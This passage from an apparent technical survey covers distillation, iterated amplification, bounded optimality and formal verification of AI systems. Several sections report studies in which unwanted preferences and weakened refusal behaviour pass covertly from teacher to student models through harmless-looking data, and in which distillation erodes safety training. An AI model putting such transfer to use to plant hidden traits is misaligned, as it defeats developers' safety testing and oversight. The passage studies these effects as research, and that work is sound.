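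Ordinary distillation trains the student on text the teacher wrote, which reduces KL(teacher ‖ student). On-policy distillation usually reduces KL(student ‖ teacher), which penalizes the student more heavily for doing what the teacher almost never does. If the teacher takes a harmful action once in a million times and the student takes it 1% of the time, KL(teacher ‖ student) is 0.010 nats and KL(student ‖ teacher) is 0.082 nats.

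In the situations that come up in training, a low value of this loss always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability, which is why Thinking Machines Lab calls the loss "unhackable". This guarantee doesn't extend to other situations. If one prompt in a million triggers the harmful action and training uses 100,000 prompts, there is a 90% chance that training includes no such prompt.

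### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an alignment plan that relies on repeated distillation. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call it iterated amplification and intend it for tasks that are too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. A person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives these to copies of an AI assistant. A new assistant learns to reproduce the whole team's answers, and the person then works with copies of the new assistant. If *H* is the person and *A*ₙ is the assistant after *n* rounds, then

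$$A_{n+1}=\text{Distil}(\text{Amplify}(H,A_n))$$

AlphaZero improves in a similar way, with tree search in place of the team.

The argument that alignment can survive this process is by induction. The first assistant is weak and learns from the person directly. If one assistant is aligned, so is the team, because a person directs the team and the assistants only help. The team is also more capable than the next assistant it trains, so it can judge that assistant's answers. The next assistant is then aligned too, provided distillation preserves alignment. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's plan, presents this as a hope, and adds that any components that are not learned, such as search, must also preserve alignment.

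Critics object that small losses compound. Suppose an assistant fails on 1% of questions, a team needs ten answers from it, and a single failure spoils the result. The team fails 9.6% of the time. Even if the next assistant copies the team perfectly, a team that needs ten answers from that assistant fails 63% of the time, and the team after that fails almost always.

Christiano's answer is reliability amplification, organizing each team so that it fails less often than its members do. For example, the team could put each question to three copies of the assistant and take the majority answer. If each copy fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, a vote fails only 0.03% of the time, and a team that needs ten votes fails 0.3% of the time. The failure rate over repeated rounds then depends on how accurate the distillation is. If each round of copying adds 0.5 percentage points, the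 rate settles at about 0.6%. If it adds a full point, the rate stays below 3% for eight rounds but passes 50% in the fourteenth. A few successful rounds are therefore weak evidence that the process is stable. Copies of the same network also tend to fail on the same inputs, and if they always do, voting has no effect.

### Traits that transfer unasked

A student can also pick up traits that nobody meant to transfer. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model instructed to love owls could pass this preference on through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. They had the model continue number sequences, discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then often named the owl as its favourite animal.

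Their theorem assumes that the student and the teacher share an initialization, meaning that they start from the same weights, and that the teacher has since taken one small training step Δ. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the network's outputs on some input change with its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. A small step by the student to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's is

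$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\;\ge\;0$$

To a first approximation, then, the student never moves away from what the teacher learned, whatever input it trains on. The proof needs the shared initialization because it makes *J* the same for both models (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026). If the two matrices differed, the overlap could be negative. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem's guarantee covers only the first training step.

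*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines a whole training run of one of Cloud's experiments. The teacher is a small network that learns to recognize handwritten digits and has three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student learns to match only those three outputs, on images of random noise. It still classified 55% of real digits correctly, where guessing would give about 10%. On 78% of steps, the student's update overlapped positively with the direction that improves digit recognition, although the average overlap was tiny. When the researchers removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the three outputs as well as before.

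Later experiments on language models give conflicting results about when the effect occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to each weight matrix instead of all the weights. They found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually when they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer in three models when training changed all the weights. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) produced the effect without LoRA by altering the teacher's internal activations instead of its prompt.

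*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits much of this. After training on about 26,000 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible LoRA add-on named the cat 87% of the time. A student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time, and needed far more data to acquire the preference. Penalties that keep the student's weights near their starting point strengthened the transfer, so limiting how far the weights can move is not a reliable defence. Feng and colleagues suggest that such constraints favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to account for its numbers.

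A shared initialization is not strictly necessary either. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student. In small Pythia models, this happened in 97% of runs when the teacher and student came from the same model, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among those runs. When the models differed in both initial weights and training data order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. They also found transfer under on-policy distillation.

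Skills can transfer in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters wrote answers to ordinary instructions, and training a student on these answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from about 27% to 60%.

### Whether safety training survives

These results suggest that a teacher with weakened safety training could make its students less safe through harmless data. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by suppressing the part of a model's internal activity associated with refusal. Students were trained on the altered model's answers to 1,000 harmless prompts, then given 100 harmful requests. The most heavily altered Qwen2.5 teacher gave unsafe answers to 92 of these requests and its student to 60, compared with 6 for a student of the unaltered model. With Llama-2,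 the student of a teacher that gave 45 unsafe answers gave only 5, but the student of a teacher that gave 97 gave 33. Every student had the same base model as its teacher.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found a similar effect across model families. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid it, and had both answer science questions. A smaller Qwen model that learned from the harm-avoiding teacher's correct answers later avoided harm in 59% of test scenarios, compared with 31% for one that learned from the other teacher. With an IBM Granite model as the student, the figures were 52% and 28%. The two teachers would have chosen differently on about 2% of the tokens, and excluding these from training reduced the gap by 29% for the Qwen student and 59% for Granite. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model.

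A student does not reliably inherit its teacher's safe behaviour. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a student that gave unsafe answers to 43 of 50 harmful medical prompts, compared with 33 for its teacher and 23 for its own base model. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks eroded refusals in several model families. Training on a teacher's safe answers to dangerous prompts may not help either. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), only 3.1% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the teacher, but the students became less safe. The paper suggests that distillation magnified the teacher's small flaws. Ordinary fine-tuning may also be responsible, since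 it can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that on-policy distillation transferred a teacher's misaligned behaviour more strongly than training on the teacher's text did, and that distilling from an aligned teacher could restore alignment in a misaligned student. *SafeSteer* (2026) uses the method to teach refusal. Its teacher refuses nearly everything, including harmless requests, but its students learned to refuse without copying this over-refusal.

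### What the student needs of its own

A proof about the teacher does not apply to the student, so the student needs its own check, as does every new assistant in iterated amplification. The check has to include behaviour that the distillation data did not cover. Tang and Yen found no consistent difference between their students on standard refusal tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the difference in harm avoidance. Supervised fine-tuning for safety after the distillation lowered harm avoidance. Preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, raised it but did not remove the original teacher's influence.

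Tests should also concentrate on critical states. If the student in the boiler example opens the valve in all 300 of 300 randomly chosen critical states, the operator can be 95% confident that it fails in less than 1% of them. Testing randomly chosen decisions would take about 300,000 trials to include that many critical states. The states should come from the student's own runs, because the student may reach some that the controller never did. But a 1% failure rate would still burst the boiler about every 28 hours, and showing that it bursts at most once in ten years would take almost a million critical tests without a failure. For a student as small as the 31-node tree, a solver can check every state at once.

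## Proofs about the best program a given machine can run

A designer can make the machine part of the problem and look for the program that performs best on that machine, instead of approximating an ideal agent. A proof about that program already accounts for the machine's speed and memory, so the designer does not later have to replace unlimited computation with a method that needs less.

### Bounded optimality

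Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give the standard definition. A machine *M* has a finite set of programs *L_M* that it can run. If *V*(*p*, *M*, **E**) is the average score of program *p* on *M* over a stated distribution of environments **E**, the bounded-optimal program is

$$p_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{p\,\in\,L_M}V(p,M,\mathbf{E})$$

Perfect rationality instead takes the maximum over all policies, including those that no program on *M* could carry out in time. A program that eventually gives the right answer, however late, has what Russell and Subramanian call calculative rationality. In tournament chess, a program that searches every line of play to the end would find the best move, but it would take perhaps 10^50 times too long.

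A bounded-optimal chess program must exist, because a computer can hold only finitely many programs and at least one of them has the highest average score. The definition does not help anyone find it. For a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, the number of possible programs has about 20 million digits.

Bounded optimality also differs from what the statistician I. J. Good called type II rationality, which means deciding optimally how long to think. By that standard, an agent chooses, for each decision, the computations that lead to the best result, taking into account the resources they use. Such a chess player would examine whichever positions lead it to the best move before time runs out. But working out which positions those are may take longer than the search itself. Type II rationality leaves out this extra work, while bounded optimality includes it, because everything a program does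 to control its own thinking takes up the machine's time.

### Sorting mail before a deadline

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It can use several neural networks, which differ in running time and accuracy. A program is a list of networks to run in order, and at the deadline the machine uses the output of the most accurate network that has finished.

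If the deadline is known, the best program is the single most accurate network that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but every second has a fixed cost, the best program is the single network with the highest accuracy minus the cost of its running time. If the deadline is random and a signal announces its arrival, a list of networks can do better than any one of them.

Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. A fast network takes 1 second and is right 60% of the time, a medium one takes 2 seconds and is right 75% of the time, and a slow one takes 4 seconds and is right 95% of the time. A letter with no answer scores 0. Used alone, the fast, medium and slow networks score 0.54, 0.60 and 0.57 on average.

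To find the best list, the designer needs to consider only lists in increasing order of accuracy, because running a less accurate network after a more accurate one changes nothing. Let *S*(*i*, *t*) be the best score of any list that ends with network *i* finishing at time *t*. If network *i* takes time *t_i* and has accuracy *q_i*, and *F*(*t*) is the probability that the deadline comes by time *t*, then

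$$S(i,t)=\max_{k<i}\Big[S(k,\,t-t_i)+(q_i-q_k)\,\big(1-F(t)\big)\Big]$$

Here *k* is the previous network, and *k* = 0 stands for an empty list with a score of 0. Finishing network *i* raises the accuracy from *q_k* to *q_i*, but only if the deadline has not passed. In the example, the fast network finishes after 1 second and contributes 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Running the slow one next adds 0.35 × 0.5, for a total of 0.715. Running the medium one between them delays the slow one's finish to 7 seconds and lowers the total to 0.705. So the best program leaves out the medium network, even though it has the highest score on its own.

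With 40 networks that take 1 to 40 seconds, there are about a trillion lists in increasing order, but the designer can fill in the table in about 1.3 million steps. In simulations with 40 networks, the best list scored about 7% more than the best single network when letters arrived every ten seconds on average. The list's score hardly changed when the arrival times became less regular.

If the designer has to learn the networks and their accuracies from data, this guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow. If each network is within ε of the best possible for its running time, and each accuracy estimate is within ε′ of the truth, the resulting program scores at most ε + 2ε′ below the optimum. With both errors at 0.01, the loss is at most 0.03 per letter. The bound has no factor like the square of the effective horizon, because a mistake on one letter does not affect the next.

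### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Exact optimality is hard to prove for more complicated programs, and a small change to the hardware can alter which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program *p* has it if there are constants *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every program *p′* and every *n* > *n*₀,

$$V^*(p,\,kM,\,n)\;\ge\;V^*(p',\,M,\,n)$$

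*V\** is the program's lowest score in any environment of complexity *n*, and *kM* is the same machine made *k* times faster. So *p* needs only a constant factor of extra speed to match any other program. If the only aim is to solve a problem correctly and quickly, the programs with this property are exactly those that computer scientists call optimal up to a constant factor. The constant still matters in practice, and Russell and Subramanian would not be satisfied with an enormous *k*.

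The weaker property makes it possible to handle unknown deadlines. Many algorithms must know in advance how long they may run. In 1991, Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein published a way to combine such algorithms into an interruptible program, which can give a useful answer whenever somebody stops it. The program runs the best algorithm for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. When interrupted, it returns the best answer so far.

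This construction needs a machine four times as fast. Suppose the interruption comes after *t* seconds. One of the algorithms has a time limit *a* that is at least *t* but less than 2*t*, and its answer is at least as good as that of the best algorithm for *t* seconds. It finishes after at most 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + *a* seconds, which is less than 2*a* and therefore less than 4*t*. A machine four times as fast finishes it before the interruption. If the component algorithms are optimal only up to a factor of two in speed, the total factor is eight.

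In an example from the paper, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time within ten seconds, the best program scores 0.25. The interruptible program runs the first procedure twice and then the third, which finishes after 11 seconds. It scores 0.16 on the same machine but 0.55 on one four times as fast. The designer can build the interruptible program without knowing how the deadlines are distributed. But if delay lowers the score and no signal marks the deadline, the designer must set the quality at which the program stops.

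### AIXItl

Hutter applied a similar idea to general agents. He defined AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, to compete with every program that is at most *l* bits long and takes at most *t* steps per action. Each candidate program has to output an action together with an estimate of its own future reward, by the same measure that AIXI maximizes. If AIXItl simply followed the program with the highest estimate, a useless program that always claimed the maximum would win. It therefore works as follows:

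1. Before acting, it goes through every possible formal proof up to some length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their own value.
2. It discards programs longer than *l* bits, and cuts off any that takes more than *t* steps.
3. At each step, it runs all the remaining programs on the history so far and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

The chosen program's true value is at least its estimate, which is at least as high as any other remaining program's estimate. But a good program whose estimate is too low may lose to a worse one, and a program whose estimates are right is excluded if there is no short proof that they are.

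Before the agent can begin, it must search for proofs, which takes time exponential in their length. Each action then takes about *t*·2^*l* steps. For programs of 100 bits (*l* = 100), or about 12 characters of text, and a million steps each (*t* = 10^6), a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second would need about 40 billion years per action.

AIXItl is therefore not optimal in Russell and Subramanian's sense. Hutter's theorem compares it only with programs that run on a small machine, while AIXItl itself needs a machine about 2^*l* times as fast. An engineer with the faster machine would want the best program it can run, and the theorem does not show that AIXItl is that program. MC-AIXI-CTW runs on ordinary computers but gives up AIXItl's optimality guarantee.

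### Bounded optimality as a safety target

A bounded-optimal program can ignore a danger that its designer included in the problem. Suppose a controller meets a hazard in one episode out of a million, and mishandling it loses 1,000 points, or an average of 0.001 points per episode. If the time spent checking for the hazard lowers the score by 0.002 points per episode, the bounded-optimal program does not check. A perfectly rational agent would always check, because its computation takes no time.

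If the stated distribution leaves out the hazard, the program may respond to it in any way. Milder changes can have smaller effects. In the mail example, if letters arrive twice as fast as expected, the fast-then-slow program scores 0.48, while the best program for the new rate scores 0.54. The worst-case form of asymptotic bounded optimality does not depend on how likely each environment is, but it also covers only the environments in the stated class.

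The optimal program is also only as good as the rule used to score it. Suppose the post office gives 0 points both for sending a letter to the wrong bin and for setting it aside for a clerk. The optimal program never sets a letter aside, because a guess has some chance of being right. It will send a passport in an envelope with an unreadable address to whichever town seems most likely. A faster machine does not fix this, since it only allows programs that score higher by the same rule.

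Finding the best program can be intractable too. In the mail example, the size of the table depends on the total running time in clock ticks, so a fine clock makes it enormous. In 1994, John Binder considered algorithms that can learn about the deadline only by asking for the probability that it comes before a given time. He showed that in the worst case any such algorithm needs exponentially many questions to find the best list. With rounded numbers, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal list efficiently. But these programs are only lists of ready-made procedures, and Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve in larger classes of programs.

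They hope to build complex agents from parts that are asymptotically bounded-optimal. In 1993, Zilberstein and Russell showed how to divide computing time among the parts efficiently if the parts form a tree and each takes input from only a few others. This helps designers find a good program but doesn't help them choose the score. For safety, a designer could restrict *L_M* to programs with a proved safety property. The best of the remaining programs then has that property in every environment the proof covers, even if the score or the probabilities are wrong.

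### Deciding what to compute

Another response to the difficulty of finding the best program is metareasoning, in which a program estimates while running whether further computation is worth the resources it uses. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action worth 0.5 or an uncertain one worth 0.9 with probability 30% and 0.1 otherwise. Without further computation, it should choose the safe action. A computation that reveals the value of the uncertain action raises the expected result to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62, so it is worth running if the resources it uses are worth less than 0.12. In 1989, Russell and Eric Wefald published a method that does part of this reasoning in advance, so that a program can quickly estimate the effect of a single computation.

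An agent that judges computations one at a time will run neither of two computations that would change its choice only together, because each looks worthless alone. An exact treatment considers whole sequences of computations by describing the agent's thinking as an MDP in which the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are to run a computation or to stop and act. *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* (2025), a study of how people learn to plan, notes that solving such an MDP is often intractable and describes the hypothesis that the brain approximates a solution by reinforcement learning. Russell and Subramanian regard metareasoning methods as useful but see no reason to think that the methods' approximations are optimal in any sense.

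### When a bounded agent has converged

An operator who tests an agent before deploying it needs to know whether it will keep changing. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a bounded agent as one with a finite number of internal states. A fixed rule updates the state after each action and observation, and a policy chooses the next action based only on the state. The state includes everything that can change inside the agent, such as its memory and network weights, so the deep Q-network is a bounded agent.

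Some idealized agents cannot run on a machine with finitely many states. An agent on such a machine has only finitely many possible exploration probabilities, so its probability of exploring can approach zero only by becoming exactly zero. This rules out Inq, which explores less and less but never stops completely.

Abel and colleagues propose two definitions of convergence. Under the first, an agent's behaviour has converged when the minimum number of states needed to produce its future behaviour can no longer decrease. For example, the policy that tests the left slot machine for ten pulls needs 37 states at the start to keep track of the results. After the tenth pull, it repeats one action forever, which requires only one state, so its behaviour has converged even though it may have settled on the worse machine.

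Under the other definition, an agent's performance has converged when it can change only if the agent's internal state changes. Suppose the policy has settled on the left machine, whose payout rate later drops from 80% to 20%. The agent stays in the same state but earns less, so its performance had not converged even though its behaviour had.

These definitions clarify what an operator wants to know, but testing an agent from the outside cannot establish that it meets them, because a program with a 100-bit counter can behave one way for 10^30 steps and then switch to another.

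### CORAL's bounded learners

Kosoy leads a small research group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* lists metacognitive agents as one of the group's three main subjects. Roughly, such an agent learns about the outputs of programs as well as the outside world, and chooses which programs to run. She expects a theory of these agents to explain how an agent could reason about traps, and to lead to a formal account of self-improving systems.

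The group's papers from 2025 and 2026 study learners whose hypotheses describe the world only in part. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), for example, Kosoy considers a learner that may predict several labels at once. Other papers concern robust bandits, a version of the slot machine problem. For each machine, or arm, a hypothesis gives a set of possible outcome distributions instead of a single one. On each pull, an adversary may choose any distribution that the true hypothesis allows. The guaranteed value of an arm is the lowest expected reward in its set, and *V\** is the guaranteed value of the best arm. The regret after *T* pulls is

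$$R_T=T\,V^*-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right]$$

where *r_t* is the reward at pull *t*. Suppose the left machine pays on 40% to 90% of its pulls, in any pattern, and the right one pays on exactly 50%. Then *V\** is 0.5, and an agent that always pulls right has no regret, even if the left machine would have paid 90% of the time. This is an easier standard than ordinary regret, but the agent can meet it without having an exact description of its environment among its hypotheses.

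In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Alexander Appel and Kosoy improved an earlier regret bound for a linear version of this problem. Their bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis space instead of its square. With 100 dimensions, the agent needs 10,000 times fewer pulls for the same guarantee on average regret. Neither bound limits how long the agent takes to compute its choices.

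*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) addresses computing time. It first explains why requiring a learner to run in polynomial time, with regret per step that falls to zero, is not enough. Suppose a learner needs 2^100 steps of computation before it can act well. It can choose arbitrarily for the first 2^100 pulls, by which time the computation is small compared with the amount of data. This learner technically runs in polynomial time and its regret per step falls to zero, but it is useless for about 10^30 pulls. Kosoy and Pathak therefore also require the regret to stay below a polynomial in the size of the problem multiplied by *T*^(1−α), for some fixed α above zero.

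They prove that a learner can meet this standard if the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. The constraints must also not come too close to merely touching the ball of outcomes. A simple version of their learner records the combinations of arm and outcome that it has found to be possible from the data. It plays the arm whose worst recorded outcome is best, and extends the record when the average result falls outside it. Like UCRL2, the learner is therefore optimistic about whatever it has not yet explored. The number of extensions grows only logarithmically.

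This version plays each arm for a fixed number of pulls and has regret of order *T*^(2/3). A better version moves on as soon as the results deviate enough from the record, which reduces the regret to order √*T*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, average regret then falls below 0.01 after 10,000 pulls instead of a million. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that worked from their notes.

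Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard. If the outcomes form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. The same is true if the arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces, or if the constraints are slightly more complicated. In another example, finding the best arm is easy once the agent knows the hypothesis, but learning is still hard.

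The positive result is also weaker than bounded optimality. Kosoy and Pathak compare the learner with the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees, not with the best program for a particular machine. They prove that the running time is polynomial but do not give it in seconds, so an engineer with a deadline would still have to measure it.

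## From a specification to verified code

A guarantee about an algorithm covers a running program only if the program does what the algorithm prescribes. Engineers can prove this by refinement, which means showing that an abstract specification allows every behaviour of the concrete program. They usually write the proof in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), which checks every step mechanically.

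### A speed limiter

Suppose the specification for a car's speed controller is that the speed starts at 0 and may then change in any way within the range 0 to 100 km/h. The program stores the speed it sets as a whole number *n* of tenths of a km/h, and *n* starts at 0. When the driver accelerates, the program adds 5 to *n* if *n* is below 1,000. When the driver brakes, it subtracts 5 if *n* is above 0.

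To prove refinement, an engineer chooses a relation *R* between program states *s* and specification states σ. The engineer then shows that the two starting states are related and that the specification can match every step of the program:

$$R(s,\sigma)\ \text{ and }\ s\to s'\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{there is a } \sigma' \text{ with }\ \sigma\to\sigma'\ \text{ and }\ R(s',\sigma')$$

The relation σ = *n*/10 is too weak on its own because it allows *n* = 998, from which the program would go to 1,003, or 100.3 km/h. The program never reaches 998, since *n* starts at 0 and changes in steps of 5, but the proof has to include this fact. If the engineer adds to *R* that *n* is a multiple of 5 between 0 and 1,000, every step has a match. This added condition is an invariant, meaning that it holds in every state the program can reach. It follows by induction that *n* never exceeds 1,000, though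 the proof doesn't show that the engine obeys the program.

### The seL4 kernel

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) applied this method to a complete operating-system kernel, the part of the system with unrestricted access to the hardware. They proved that 8,700 lines of C code refine an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel does, by proving that the code refines a detailed design and that the design refines the specification. Under the proof's assumptions, the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, whatever programs its users run.

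Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, including 9 for tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. In the proof about the design, 80% of the effort went into invariants. Testing and early use had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and verification uncovered another 144. Changing the kernel afterwards can also take a lot of proof work. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code but required about a person-year of additional proof.

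The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. According to the seL4 project's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now verifies the compiled code for some types of processor. The project still assumes that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof also cannot show that the specification describes what users want.

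*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) shortens this list of assumptions for xv6, a small Unix-like system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Its theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel running on a detailed model of a RISC-V computer, so it covers the compiler's output, the assembly code, the start-up code and a disk that writes directly to memory. AI agents helped write the 1.6 million lines of proof, while the two researchers planned the framework and were closely involved in designing the intermediate specifications. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard processor model, so even the hardware assumptions can contain mistakes. The theorem restricts what the system may output but does not require it to output anything, so a kernel that hung forever would satisfy it.

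### Which properties carry over

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) distinguish properties of single runs from properties of sets of runs, which they call hyperproperties. "The speed never exceeds 100 km/h" is a property of single runs. If it holds for every run the specification allows, it also holds for every run of a program that refines the specification, because the specification allows all of the program's runs.

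Secrecy is a hyperproperty, since checking it requires comparing runs with different secrets. Suppose a specification allows a program to print any digit, whatever the secret digit is. An observer learns nothing from the output, because every output is possible with every secret. A program that always prints the secret refines this specification, since the specification allows each of its runs, but it reveals the secret. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* (2003) calls this the "refinement paradox" and traces it to choices that a specification leaves open. The seL4 project has a separate proof of confidentiality, which does not cover secrets that leak through the timing of operations. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not yet proved that one xv6 process cannot leak data to another.

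Expected reward and regret are averages over runs, so they have the same problem. Suppose an engineer specifies Thompson sampling as "draw any hypothesis whose posterior weight is above zero". A program that always draws the hypothesis that the left slot machine is stingy refines this specification. If the machine is in fact generous, the program loses 0.3 coins on every pull, while exact Thompson sampling has regret of order √*T* over *T* pulls.

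The specification therefore has to include the probabilities. In probabilistic refinement, the specification allows a set of probability distributions for each step, and the program's distribution must be in that set. If a lower bound on expected reward holds for every way of choosing among the allowed distributions, it also holds for the program.

To transfer a regret theorem to a program, an engineer can prove that the program gives each action the same probability as the algorithm in the theorem, after every possible history. The program then has the same regret as the algorithm in every environment. If the probabilities are only close, the differences can add up, as they do when a network clones an expert. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the two distributions over actions are within total variation distance η at each step, the program's expected regret over *T* steps exceeds the algorithm's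 by at most *T*²η.

If a program chooses between two actions and rounds one action's probability down to a multiple of 2^−32, η is at most 2.3 × 10^−10. The bound is about 230 coins for a million steps, but 230 million coins for a billion steps.

### Machine-checked learning algorithms

Existing proofs about learning systems each cover only part of the path from a theorem to a working agent. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) verified code for training. Their system, Certigrad, estimates the gradient, which indicates how to change a network's weights to reduce its errors. They proved in Lean that the estimates are right on average, but not that training ends with good weights. The proof also assumes exact real numbers, while the running system uses a conventional numerical library.

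Other projects verify planning with a known model, where the agent has nothing to learn. *CertRL* (2020) proves in Coq that value iteration and a related method, policy iteration, converge to the best values and policies for MDPs with discounting. Convergence in the limit doesn't bound the number of iterations needed. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses Isabelle, which can turn suitable definitions into executable code.

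*Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) refines a planning algorithm to a working program for MDPs whose states consist of many variables, such as a system of 100 switches. The algorithm must solve linear programs, which are optimization problems with linear constraints. The researchers verified a checker for the solver's answers instead of the solver itself, because checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, suppose a solver claims that the maximum of *x* + *y*, given *x* + 2*y* ≤ 4 and 2*x* + *y* ≤ 4, is 8/3, at *x* = *y* = 4/3. Adding the two constraints and dividing by 3 gives *x* + *y* ≤ 8/3, which confirms the claim however the solver found it.

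*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves in Lean that the estimates of Q-learning, an algorithm for agents that learn from experience, converge to the true optimal values with probability 1. Zhang wrote the proof partly because published convergence proofs have contained serious errors. The theorem requires a finite MDP, a separate estimate for every state-action pair, and a fixed policy that keeps trying every pair, so it does not cover the deep Q-network. It also gives no rate of convergence. The proof does not produce a runnable program because the updates use exact real numbers, which Lean labels "noncomputable". One step about conditional averages, which a person would consider obvious, took about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project.

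Some regret bounds also have machine-checked proofs. *Accelerated Dopant Screening in Oxide Semiconductors via Multi-Fidelity Contextual Bandits* (2026) includes a Lean proof of a regret bound of order *d*√(*T* log *T*) for an algorithm that can select materials to test. The proof takes 12 standard facts about matrices as axioms, and Lean does not check whether the researchers stated them correctly. An earlier project, cited in *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (2026), also verified running code. In 2018, Samuel Merten, Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart used Coq to verify an implementation of multiplicative weights, a method that gives less weight to options that have done badly. They proved that its regret per step, compared with the best single option, approaches zero.

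*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) provides the most complete chain from specification to verified code for controllers of physical systems such as ground robots. It starts from a model of the controller and its physical surroundings that engineers have proved safe, and produces machine code with a proof that safety carries over. To account for rounding, the code stores a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, so it cannot treat a speed between 99.9 and 100.1 km/h as below 100. The proof still assumes that the physical model is accurate, which verified monitors check while the system runs. VeriPhy does not guarantee anything about reward.

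### AI systems that write verified code

The cost of these proofs is falling quickly. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of problems in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), general-purpose coding agents solved 93 to 100 of 100 verification tasks in Lean, though on a different benchmark. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that using agents reduced the cost of writing verified security software by a factor of roughly 20 to 40.

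Larger projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 projects with several interdependent modules that required them to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27 projects but proved none of the specifications in the hardest ones. Agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building up the shared lemmas that a large proof needs.

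A high success rate can also mean little if the specifications are weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no formal statement of what they should output, so the verifier had checked only basic properties, such as whether they terminate. Only 1.9% had a statement that referred to a definition in the specification.

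Even a statement that refers to the specification may be too weak. In an example from the paper, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least 0, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. Vempaty and colleagues' system ensures that every proof refers to the specification, yet 11% to 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests.

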